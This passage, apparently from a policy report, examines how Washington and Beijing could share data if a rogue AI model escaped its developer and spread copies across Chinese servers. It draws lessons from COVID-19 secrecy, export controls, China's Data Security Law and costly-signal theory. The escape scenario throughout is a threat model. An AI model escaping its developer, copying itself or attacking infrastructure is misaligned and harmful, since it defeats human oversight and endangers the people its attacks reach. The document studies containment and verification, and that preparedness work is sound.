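If *b* is 5 and *L* is 100, the government should withhold the records whenever *q* is above 5 percent, so it could be 90 percent sure of its innocence and still refuse. Sharing is easy before anyone raises the question of fault, because *L* is still small. Each accusation raises *L* and makes refusal more likely, whether or not the accusation is true.

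A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. If a guilty government would always withhold its records and an innocent one would do so four times in five, a refusal should raise an observer's estimate of guilt from 50 percent to only about 56 percent. In 2021, American analysts attributed China's conduct partly to its own uncertainty about what an investigation might find and partly to frustration at political pressure. Either main explanation for the pandemic could also have embarrassed China. A laboratory accident would reflect badly on Chinese science, and the trade in wild animals at markets like Huanan was illegal. The WHO's advisers noted that this illegality may have made officials less able to document and share what was sold there.

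The dispute over fault sharpened in March 2020. On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. Within days President Trump was calling the coronavirus the "Chinese virus." After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. Beijing said the tariffs were a response to unfair pricing, but many Australians took them as punishment. When the WHO proposed audits of Wuhan's laboratories in July 2021, Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, accused it of "arrogance towards science." Laboratory audits are routine, but by then Chinese officials were almost bound to see one as a search for proof against them.

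But foreign blame can't fully explain China's secrecy. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about the disease, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory nine days later, both before Washington had accused anyone. Local officials had reason to fear their own superiors, and China already controlled information tightly. American accusations probably strengthened an existing habit of secrecy.

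The US didn't release its own files either, presumably to protect its sources, so Beijing could not examine the evidence for the charge against it. Americans still disagree about keeping those files secret. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports a retired officer's view that the intelligence reports were still readable after officials had removed the sensitive parts, which undercuts the government's claim that it can't release more.

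### What China did after SARS

China was more open about SARS, an earlier coronavirus that killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. When the virus jumped from animals to people again at the end of 2003, Chinese authorities tested 18 animals at a market in Guangdong province and found it in 14. They then visited farms in 12 provinces that had bred civets, a small wild mammal, for the market. All 1,107 samples from the farms tested negative, but scientists had enough data to work out how the virus had changed as it adapted to people. The WHO's advisers have received no comparable data about the farms that supplied the Huanan market.

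Chinese officials hid the scale of the SARS outbreak for months, until the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing in April 2003. The dismissals may have made the later research politically safer, because the leadership had already admitted a failure and blamed particular people for it.

In the spring of 2004 SARS escaped from a government laboratory in Beijing. Nine people caught it and one died. China announced the cases, investigated with help from the WHO and punished several officials. Beijing has therefore admitted a laboratory accident before, when the harm was small and nobody abroad was demanding billions of dollars. A government or company whose AI escapes would probably also find it easiest to admit it before the copies have done much damage. Even then, an early admission is not guaranteed, since OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia about a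 breach in which nobody had been hurt.

### Whether an AI emergency would go the same way

Seven years after the first cases, scientists still can't say for certain where COVID-19 came from. Investigators could probably identify an escaped AI model's country of origin much sooner, because its developer could usually recognise it within days. They might still argue about whether someone had released it on purpose.

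Even if governments knew who had developed a rogue AI, they could still fight over blame. American intelligence agencies agreed that COVID-19 was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials did not know of the virus before the outbreak. Washington wasn't accusing Beijing of an attack, but the two governments still fell out over whether there had been an accident and a cover-up. Beijing could likewise believe that an American model had escaped by mistake and still demand compensation. American officials and company lawyers would then become much more careful about what information they shared.

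The three-country case would reverse the roles in the pandemic. The government asking for data would be the one whose company was at fault, so China would have less to hide about the escape itself. But if Washington sent its warning on Monday and the copies on Chinese servers shut down a hospital on Wednesday, Beijing's records would show what its officials had done in between. If people died, those records could be evidence against China, and Beijing would have the same reason to withhold them as it had to withhold the patient records.

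An AI emergency might be over, or out of hand, before politicians began to argue. That speed could help, because the most useful data on COVID-19 came out in the more than two months between the first notice from Wuhan and the worst of the public accusations. But the genome came 11 days after the notice, and a delay that long would give a rogue AI far too much time to spread. After the pandemic, officials might also consider within the first hour that a foreign court could award damages over what they disclose, which few of them expected in 2020.

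The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they left the detailed rules for sharing samples and genetic sequences to a later annex. Russia abstained, and the United States was already leaving the organisation, which it formally left in January 2026. China complains in its white paper that Washington had by then stopped reporting bird flu to the WHO. If governments still find it this hard to agree on what they must share after a pandemic, they are unlikely to improvise a full exchange of data during an AI emergency.

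A narrower exchange is more plausible. The genome was so useful partly because laboratories could act on it without knowing how the outbreak began. States could likewise act on network addresses and file fingerprints shared through an incident channel that left out attribution.

But sharing only part of the information about an AI incident is harder than it was for the virus. Doctors did not need the Wuhan laboratory's records to treat patients or make vaccines. The developer's log of an escape would show which flaw the model had used, which defenders would need to know, but it might also show that staff had ignored warnings. The company could limit its legal risk by sending only a description of the flaw and keeping the rest for a later inquiry. But the rest would include the best evidence that nobody had ordered the attack, which Beijing and Moscow would most want to see.

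## Legal limits on sharing incident data between the United States and China

Besides fearing lawsuits, the American company would also have reason to hesitate because the United States and China both restrict what their companies and officials can send abroad. An incident message would have to contain at least a file fingerprint of the escaped model. In the three-country case, an engineer in California could lawfully send that fingerprint to a Chinese hosting company on the night of the escape. An engineer at the hosting company who found a match could probably tell the American company, but would break Chinese law by telling the FBI without permission.

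### What the American company could send

US export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. One exception, set out in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets Americans send certain hacking-related items abroad without a licence. It does not apply to government users in a group of countries that includes China, even for incident response. According to HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021), the regulation makes an allowance for the national response teams of Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are also in the group, but not for China's.

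A fingerprint is not a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, explains in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that the controls cover tools that create, direct or deliver software for breaking into computers, and the know-how for developing such software. They don't cover describing attackers' methods, naming a product with a flaw or warning a network's owner about a possible break-in. The bureau doesn't mention fingerprints, but a fingerprint reveals less than any of these. The engineer could therefore send it to a private company or to CNCERT, China's national response team.

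The rule would matter more if Chinese defenders needed tools. Suppose the American company had a kit that defenders could use to test their own machines by breaking into them the same way the escaped model did. It could send the kit without a licence to a private Chinese hosting company that was responsible for fixing the problem, but not to CNCERT. An internet or telecoms provider also counts as a government user if the state owns at least 25 percent of it, which would include China's largest telecoms companies. In an example from BIS, an American training a private company's security staff in a country like China would need a licence if government officials were also attending. By the same reasoning, the engineer could share the kit on a call with the hosting company without a licence, but would need one if someone from CNCERT were also on the call.

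Explaining how the break-in works is legally easier, because the controls on know-how don't apply when someone shares it to deal with an incident. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) notes that this is true whether or not the recipient is a government. But *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the rules as requiring a licence for any activity related to disclosing a vulnerability to a body associated with the Chinese government. The regulation supports Law360's reading, but a company lawyer who had to decide quickly and remembered only Linklaters' would probably tell the engineer to wait.

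The company could avoid the licence by giving the kit to a US agency to send, because exports by or for the government generally don't need one. It could also publish the material, since the regulations don't cover published software and information. Beijing would then receive it at the same time as everyone else, without having to accept anything from Washington, but the escaped model could also read it.

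A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that give China or Russia access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, such as health, financial and location records. For ordinary personal identifiers, the threshold is 100,000 people. A digital fingerprint or a list of server addresses would fall far below that, but a full set of customer logs might not. The rule mainly concerns commercial deals and exempts the US government's official business.

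### The call to Washington

A U.S. company would probably want to report an incident to its own government first, but the law protecting such reports is less secure than it was. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share threat information with federal agencies and each other by limiting their liability, exempting the information from public records requests, and preserving legal privilege.

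The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on 30 September 2025 and was out of force for six weeks. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026 before Congress renewed it in early February, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). A further stopgap keeps its protections in place only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Business groups want Congress to extend them to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

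The call would still be legal if the act lapsed. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that companies may still share information, but without the act's protections. A company that already feared being sued over its escaped model would have more reason than most to worry about losing those protections.

The act doesn't deal with messages to China, but it helps Washington get information that it can then pass on. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* reports that after the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telecoms networks, companies worked with the FBI, and the government shared what they found with 80 other countries. That is a useful precedent for passing on technical warnings, although those warnings were about China.

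### What American officials could send

Classification depends on where information came from as well as what it reveals. A fingerprint from the company's own files would normally be unclassified. The same fingerprint would probably be secret if the National Security Agency had found it by watching a Chinese server, because sending it could reveal the agency's access to that server. Agencies often deal with this by writing a version that leaves out the source.

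The president can declassify information at once. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency head can also release classified information to people not normally allowed to see it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. That condition would be easy to meet if an AI had attacked a hospital, but harder if it had only rented servers.

A law passed in 1999 as part of the defence budget for 2000 is less flexible. It forbids the defence secretary to authorise contacts with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain American capabilities, including surveillance and advanced ways of fighting. It exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations. The secretary could decide that a list of addresses posed no such risk, but US Cyber Command, which is part of the military, could not freely explain to Chinese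 officers how it had tracked the AI. An incident channel between civilian agencies would largely avoid the problem.

### What a Chinese engineer could send back

American law would allow a useful warning to China, but Washington would also need to know whether the Chinese host had found anything. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign justice or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines "data" as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), so even a one-line log entry confirming a match would count. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the law also applies to multinational companies in China, so an American cloud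 company's Chinese branch could not avoid it.

An engineer who sent the match to the FBI without approval could face a personal fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) if the consequences were serious. The company could be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. Approval might be hard to get at short notice because, according to Gibson Dunn (2021), the law doesn't identify the authority that grants it.

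Article 36 doesn't mention foreign companies, so the engineer could probably reply to the American company. But that company would want to tell the FBI, and a cautious Chinese lawyer might see the reply as indirectly giving data to a foreign police force. Chinese law also restricts sending "important data" abroad. The fingerprint of an American model is unlikely to qualify, but a map of the power company's network where it was found might.

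A 2018 Chinese law on international criminal judicial assistance similarly bans giving foreign countries evidence or help for criminal cases without the consent of Chinese authorities. The FBI would probably treat the model's break-ins as possible crimes, and the law would then apply. Formal requests between the two countries' justice systems often take months. Washington would do better to have the State Department ask for technical help in stopping the copies, and to keep any criminal case separate.

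### Telling foreigners about a software flaw

China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, would limit what its researchers could tell the United States. Duan and Xie (2021) explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* that people who look for flaws may not tell foreigners about undisclosed ones, except for the company that provides the product. If a Chinese researcher discovered that a rogue AI was using an undisclosed flaw in Windows, the researcher could tell Microsoft but not the AI's developer. If the flaw was in a Chinese router, the researcher could not tell any American.

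Product makers must report security flaws to China's industry ministry within two days, and the deadline also applies to network operators, according to Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares these reports with the police and CNCERT, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor linked to military hacking. An American engineer who explained an unpatched flaw to a Chinese host could therefore be giving it to Chinese state hackers. The loss would be smaller than usual, since the AI would already be using the flaw on Chinese servers, where Chinese investigators might find it themselves.

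The rules had an early test in the Log4j case. Log4j is free software that a very large number of servers use to keep records. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out servers, found a serious flaw in it and told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. The following month the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The penalty was mild, and the ministry objected to the missing report, not to the company telling Apache. But other Chinese companies would have learned to inform the government first.

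Rules in force since 1 November 2025 give most companies in China four hours to report a serious cyber incident to the provincial internet regulator, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, according to Mondaq's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect*. The reports must eventually include clues about the attacker, the attack's route and the flaws it exploited, which is much of what the US government would want to know.

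To count as serious in China, an incident must meet a threshold such as disrupting essential services for more than 100,000 people or causing direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. A copy of a rogue AI that quietly paid for its server would meet neither threshold. If it did more damage, Beijing could receive a detailed report within hours but would have no duty to share it with anyone abroad.

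China's state secrets and counter-espionage laws are vaguer. The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law extended it to data and other material "related to national security and interests," without defining the phrase. Officials could also classify the incident after the engineer had found the match. To be sure of staying out of trouble, an engineer would send nothing without written approval from someone senior.

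### Who could set the rules aside

| Rule | Could it block a fingerprint? | Who could permit the message | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | No | Commerce Department, for controlled tools | Usually weeks; much less if a US agency sends them |
| US classification | Only if it came from a secret source | President, or agency head in an emergency | At once |
| US law on military contacts | Unlikely | Defence secretary, by judging the risk; otherwise Congress | At once, or by using a civilian agency |
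| US bulk data rule | No | Justice Department, for larger data sets | Official business is already exempt |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes, if it goes to foreign police or courts | An authority the law doesn't name | No deadline in the law |
| China's 2018 judicial assistance law | Yes, if it is for a foreign criminal case | Chinese justice, police and security authorities | Commonly months |
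| China's rules on software flaws | No | Ministries, by agreeing to publish a flaw | No fixed time |
| China's secrecy and espionage laws | Possibly | The agency concerned, or the leadership | At once, if leaders order it |

Presidents and party leaders could overcome almost all of these obstacles. The main exception is the 1999 law, which Washington could avoid by keeping the military out of the exchange. But the engineers at Chinese hosting companies who would find the copies would need permission before sharing data, from officials who might be asleep or might not yet believe there was an emergency. If the copies doubled every three hours, there would be 16 times as many after a 12-hour wait for approval.

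### Whether the law is a pretext

A sceptic could argue that these legal limits wouldn't matter in a real emergency, because governments often set rules aside when they feel threatened. On this view, a government that refused to share data would be acting out of distrust and using the law as an excuse. The Conficker case gives this some support, because Chinese authorities blocked the worm's domain names quickly once they had decided to help. But that was in 2009, before China passed most of these laws, and blocking the names didn't require sending data abroad.

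The sceptic is probably right that if Xi or Trump wanted a fingerprint sent, somebody would send it. But leaders would first have to know there was an emergency, and they would learn this from the information that the rules slow down. Legal restrictions also change what companies do when no leader is paying attention. Earlier Atlantic Council research, which Cary and Del Rosso cite, found that certain Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after the US put them on an export blacklist.

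Asking for something the other side's law plainly allows would help separate a real legal obstacle from an excuse. If Beijing wouldn't let a hosting company give customer records to the FBI, it might simply be following Article 36. If it also stopped the company from telling the American developer that a fingerprint had matched, the law would be a poor explanation, and Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing had chosen not to help.

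The two governments could remove much of the problem in advance. Article 36 allows Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under international agreements, so Beijing could use the incident channel agreement to approve a short list of replies, such as whether a fingerprint had matched and whether the host had shut the server down. Beijing could also name an office to answer other requests at any hour. Washington could state publicly that sending fingerprints, addresses and descriptions of an escaped model to CNCERT needs no licence. Neither government appears to have announced anything like this by early December 2026. The Chinese approval would help more, because American engineers can already send the fingerprint, while Chinese engineers have to guess whether they can answer.

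## What could make an emergency request believable

Even if Beijing had approved a list of replies in advance, so that a Chinese engineer could lawfully tell an American company that a fingerprint had matched, Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the American account that came with the fingerprint. Predictions that the rivals would cooperate, suspect each other or cut themselves off rest mostly on how the governments see each other and the danger.

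A fourth answer is that the outcome depends on what the rival states prepared beforehand. The same officials might act on a warning that came in an agreed form, with evidence they already knew how to check, and ignore a warning with the same content that Washington had put together that night. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. But this answer fits almost any outcome unless its supporters can say which preparations matter. The useful ones would help officials tell an honest request from a dishonest one.

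### Signals that a deceiver would not send

Political scientists call an action a costly signal if an honest sender would be willing to take it but a deceiver would not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending resources up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon concedes that leaders sometimes bluff in real crises.

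Fearon was writing about leaders who want a rival to take their threats and commitments seriously, whereas Washington would want to reassure a rival. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s were often made without waiting for the Americans. An expansionist leader would not have made them.

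A signal can distinguish an honest government from a deceiver if it costs the honest government less than it gains from being believed, and costs the deceiver more than it would gain from the deception. Suppose Washington closes the American data centres where the escaped model ran, and loses business worth 50. If Washington is honest, it also gains safety worth 30, because the closed machines can no longer hold copies of the model. Its net loss is 20, so the closure is worthwhile if Beijing's help is worth 30. If Washington is lying, it gains no extra safety and loses the full 50, which is more than the 40 it would gain from the deception.

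But if a false request would yield military plans worth 100, a deceiver would close the data centres too. Closing them can therefore make a small request from Washington believable, but not a large one. Asking for less may be the least burdensome way for Washington to be believed.

### How strong the evidence must be

Few real signals perfectly separate honest senders from deceivers. A signal's strength is the chance that an honest sender would send it divided by the chance that a deceiver would. Multiplying the prior odds that the sender is honest by this ratio gives the odds after the signal.

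Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Washington is honest, or odds of 0.25. It should comply if the odds exceed *D*/*B*, where *D* is the harm from complying with a trick and *B* is the benefit of complying with an honest request. The table uses the illustrative values from the earlier discussion of this rule.

| Request | *D*/*B* | Strength needed | Most often a deceiver could send the signal, if an honest sender always would |
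|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing does the work itself | 0.33 | 1.3 | 75% of the time |
| Joint work, when Beijing can't protect itself alone | 0.4 | 1.6 | 63% |
| Joint work, when Beijing could avert most of the danger alone | 1.33 | 5.3 | 19% |
| Joint work on military networks | 3 | 12 | 8% |

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, measured the strength of such signals in a laboratory experiment. They paired 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, to play a two-round game. The computer secretly made each player "benign" or "hostile." A benign player earned the most if both cooperated, which paid $1 in the second round. A hostile player earned the most by betraying a partner who cooperated. The first round was worth from one fifth to twice as much as the second. After the first round, each player saw the other's move and guessed the other's type.

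When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative moves came from benign players. When it was worth double, nearly 85 percent did. Since about half the players were benign on average, these figures correspond to strengths of about 1.5 and 5.7. The weakest lab signals would fall just short of the 1.6 that Beijing needs in the second row of the table, and the strongest would just exceed the 5.3 in the third. However, benign players were less willing to cooperate when the first-round stakes were high, so they sent the most convincing signals least often.

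The experiment also tested a stronger claim from Kydd's later work, that states which only want security can always find signals to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. When players knew there was only a one in three chance that their partner was benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Beijing would start with less trust than that. Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to how officials would act in a crisis, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation.

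People may also discount good evidence. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals mostly changed the minds of those who needed reassurance least, which made opinions more divided. If Chinese officials react similarly, American evidence might persuade those already inclined to help but not the security services.

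### Six signals and how to fake them

Washington could send at least six kinds of signal, which the table ranks from most to least costly for a deceiver. The costs and times are rough estimates.

| Signal | Cost to a deceiver | Time if unprepared | Time if prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting observers | High, since they might find the truth | Days or weeks | Hours |
| Confirmation by a neutral party | High, if it already holds records | Weeks | Hours |
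| Closing its own data centres first | Moderate to high | Hours or days | An hour or so |
| Asking only for actions the receiver does itself | High for a spy, low for a government that wants an excuse | Minutes | Minutes |
| Admitting fault | Moderate in public, low in private | Hours | Minutes |
| Handing over the model's fingerprints | Almost none | Minutes | Minutes |

The signals that are hardest to fake are also the slowest to improvise, which is the main argument for preparing them.

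**Fingerprints.** A government staging an escape would have a real model with a real fingerprint, so sending the fingerprint would reveal little about its motives. Chinese engineers could still search for it, though they might suspect that it belonged to one of China's own hacking tools. To address that suspicion, the American company could run its model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove which model produced a given output. Chinese engineers could then send the model questions and confirm that the fingerprint matched. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a regulator could require this technology within two or three years, but notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents offering it.

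A request is more believable if it asks only for actions the receiver can carry out itself, because a spy who limits the request this way gives up most of what the deception could gain. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies renting out computing power could, with help from the authorities, continuously monitor their own machines for a rogue AI copying itself. Chinese companies would have reason to do this whether or not they believed Washington. A deceiver could still add a Chinese AI company's data centre to a list of suspected sites, but engineers who checked it would find no copies there.

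**Admitting fault.** A government that staged an AI's escape would also admit fault, so an admission alone proves little. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) recounts an earlier case of distrust, in which retired Chinese military leaders saw the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons. A public admission with a promise to pay for the damage would be stronger, because a government planning to do more damage would be promising to pay more. But a deceiver could later refuse to pay, as China refused to accept the Missouri judgment over COVID-19. An honest government might also avoid making the promise on its lawyers' advice.

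Washington could make its request more believable by closing data centres, since foreigners would notice if a popular American AI service went offline. But a deceiver could close old machines, or move the work to data centres that Beijing doesn't know about. *The Closing Window* proposes that rival states tell each other where their main AI data centres are, so Beijing would at least know which sites should have shut down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes banning groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities, though it acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist. Even an honest Washington might be unable to send this signal, because it has no clear legal power to order a wide shutdown.

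An emergency request could be more believable if Chinese engineers visited the American company and read its logs, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with monitoring designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. A deceiver could show the visitors a clean log and keep the order to attack in another building.

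An emergency request would be more believable if it came with a record made before anyone had a reason to doctor it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world that would capture traffic in a way both sides could trust. If a rogue model's files left an American data centre fitted with such a device, Beijing would not have to rely on Washington's record of the event. The device is so far only an outline design, and its record would show that the files left but not whether anyone had arranged it.

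Suppose the developer sent a neutral institute in a third country a digital fingerprint of its log every hour. The log would stay secret, but investigators could later check whether anyone had altered it afterward. Beijing might then give a clean log nearly as much weight as the company's own staff would. A deceiver would have to write the false log hour by hour from the start, before knowing what investigators would ask. A patient intelligence agency might manage that, and Beijing might not regard the institute as neutral.

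Several moderate signals can combine into strong evidence. If faking one doesn't make the others easier to fake, three signals of strength 2 would together have a strength of 8, more than the 5.3 needed in the harder case of joint work. A government that staged an escape would prepare the model, the confession and the log together, so those three would add much less. Evidence from different places is better, such as files that Chinese engineers find themselves and that match a log deposited abroad before the escape.

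### Practising before an emergency

Confidence-building measures would give both sides some of this evidence before they needed it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these measures from arms control because they reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting what a state may have.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is an ambitious example. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of nuclear tests, but disagreements over how to check compliance delayed its ratification. At the Washington summit of December 1987 they agreed to measure two explosions together, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). Each side brought its own equipment to both tests, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The treaty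 came into force in 1990.

Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes a huge American military transport plane landing near Semipalatinsk, where a local person reportedly asked, "Is this war?" Both governments had agreed on the flight months earlier. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, more than the measuring methods.

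The experiment is an imperfect model for AI. Two teams can measure the size of an explosion and compare their results, but no instrument shows whether somebody ordered an AI to escape. The experiment also took eight months to prepare, during a thaw in relations that Gorbachev had begun.

Governments could still practise the parts of an emergency request that engineers can measure. An American company could place a harmless test file on a rented server in Shanghai, and Washington could send the file's fingerprint through the incident channel. Chinese engineers would find the file with their own tools, and both sides would record how long each step took. They would repeat the exercise with a Chinese file on a server in California. Agreeing on the dates and servers beforehand would make it harder to use the drill as cover for a real intrusion.

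The United Nations has a modest version of the contact list such drills would need. In 2022, states agreed to create a worldwide directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents. *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the idea to expert reports in 2013 and 2015. By May 2024, 92 states had named their contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The UN tests the directory with "pings," which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message (UNIDIR, 2023). UNIDIR also recommends regular updates because contact details go out of date.

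The directory might matter most for Moscow, which has no AI incident channel with Washington. NAIIS, a Russian association, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Russia's delegation wanted to improve the directory and proposed UN cyber exercises for developing countries. National response teams can already train together at events such as the Global CyberDrill, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) scheduled for Dubai in May 2026.

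A prompt reply to a test message shows only that someone is monitoring the channel. Vanuatu's delegate similarly argued in a 2026 session transcribed by the United Nations that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used," not from the number of channels.

### What rivals can safely develop together

Preparing better evidence would require some joint technical work, which has risks of its own. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four. Cooperation could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They compare four areas of work against these risks:

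| Area | Main risks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Hidden flaws; inspectors learning about security | Easier |
| Shared protocols | States shaping the rules to suit themselves | Easier |
| Shared computing and software | Misuse; tampering | Harder |
| Testing what models can do | Revealing secrets or ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Harder |

Shared protocols include a common definition of an AI incident, which the September agreement between Washington and Beijing lacks. Work on verification would help inspections, but Bucknall and colleagues warn of "verification backdoors," hidden flaws that would let a state pretend to comply. They suggest developing the tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws.

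Another precedent that has been cited is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The planes could carry only approved sensors of a set resolution, and the host could inspect the plane beforehand or supply its own. A scanner for rogue AI could work in a similar way. Both governments would examine it in advance, Chinese engineers would run it on their own machines, and it would report only whether it had found a match. Such agreements may not last, however. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

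*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access, but that the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of research. For example, someone who extracted the secret keys from a chip that reports its location could fake that location.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States will probably be able to get around the technical methods until there is much more research, while the methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

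Whistleblowers could make it riskier for a state to stage an AI's escape. If 30 people knew of the plan and each had an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. But a whistleblower might not speak up until long after the emergency.

Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of chips for months. These methods could help Beijing check that a large American data centre had really stopped, but would do little to find a single copy of a rogue AI on a rented server.

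### If the emergency comes first

One objection is that governments can't improvise these measures within hours. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents may unfold faster than people can make decisions. A rogue AI would keep copying itself while officials argued over which observers to admit.

Governments could automate some emergency decisions in advance. Gruetzemacher thinks they could install circuit breakers with relatively little political difficulty. He recommends them for accidents, but a limited version might also help against an escaped model. For example, Chinese hosting companies could agree to suspend any rented server containing a file that matched a fingerprint sent through the incident channel. They would restore the server after a day unless engineers confirmed the threat. A hostile sender could abuse this by sending the fingerprint of ordinary software, so the agreement would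 need to cap the number of suspensions.

If the governments have prepared nothing, Washington can still start with requests that are safe to grant. At odds of 0.25, Beijing should comply without more evidence whenever *D*/*B* is below 0.25. For example, suspending three rented accounts might risk 5 to gain 30, a ratio of 0.17. Washington could ask for that in the first hour, send its evidence while the Chinese engineers worked, and save riskier requests until they had examined it.

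A deceiver could also begin with small steps, as hostile states in Kydd's model sometimes do while the stakes are low. Beijing should therefore judge each new request by its own risks. If copies of the AI had already reached Chinese government networks when Washington asked for help, small steps would no longer be enough. Beijing would need strong evidence before letting Americans help search those networks, and Washington might not have any ready.
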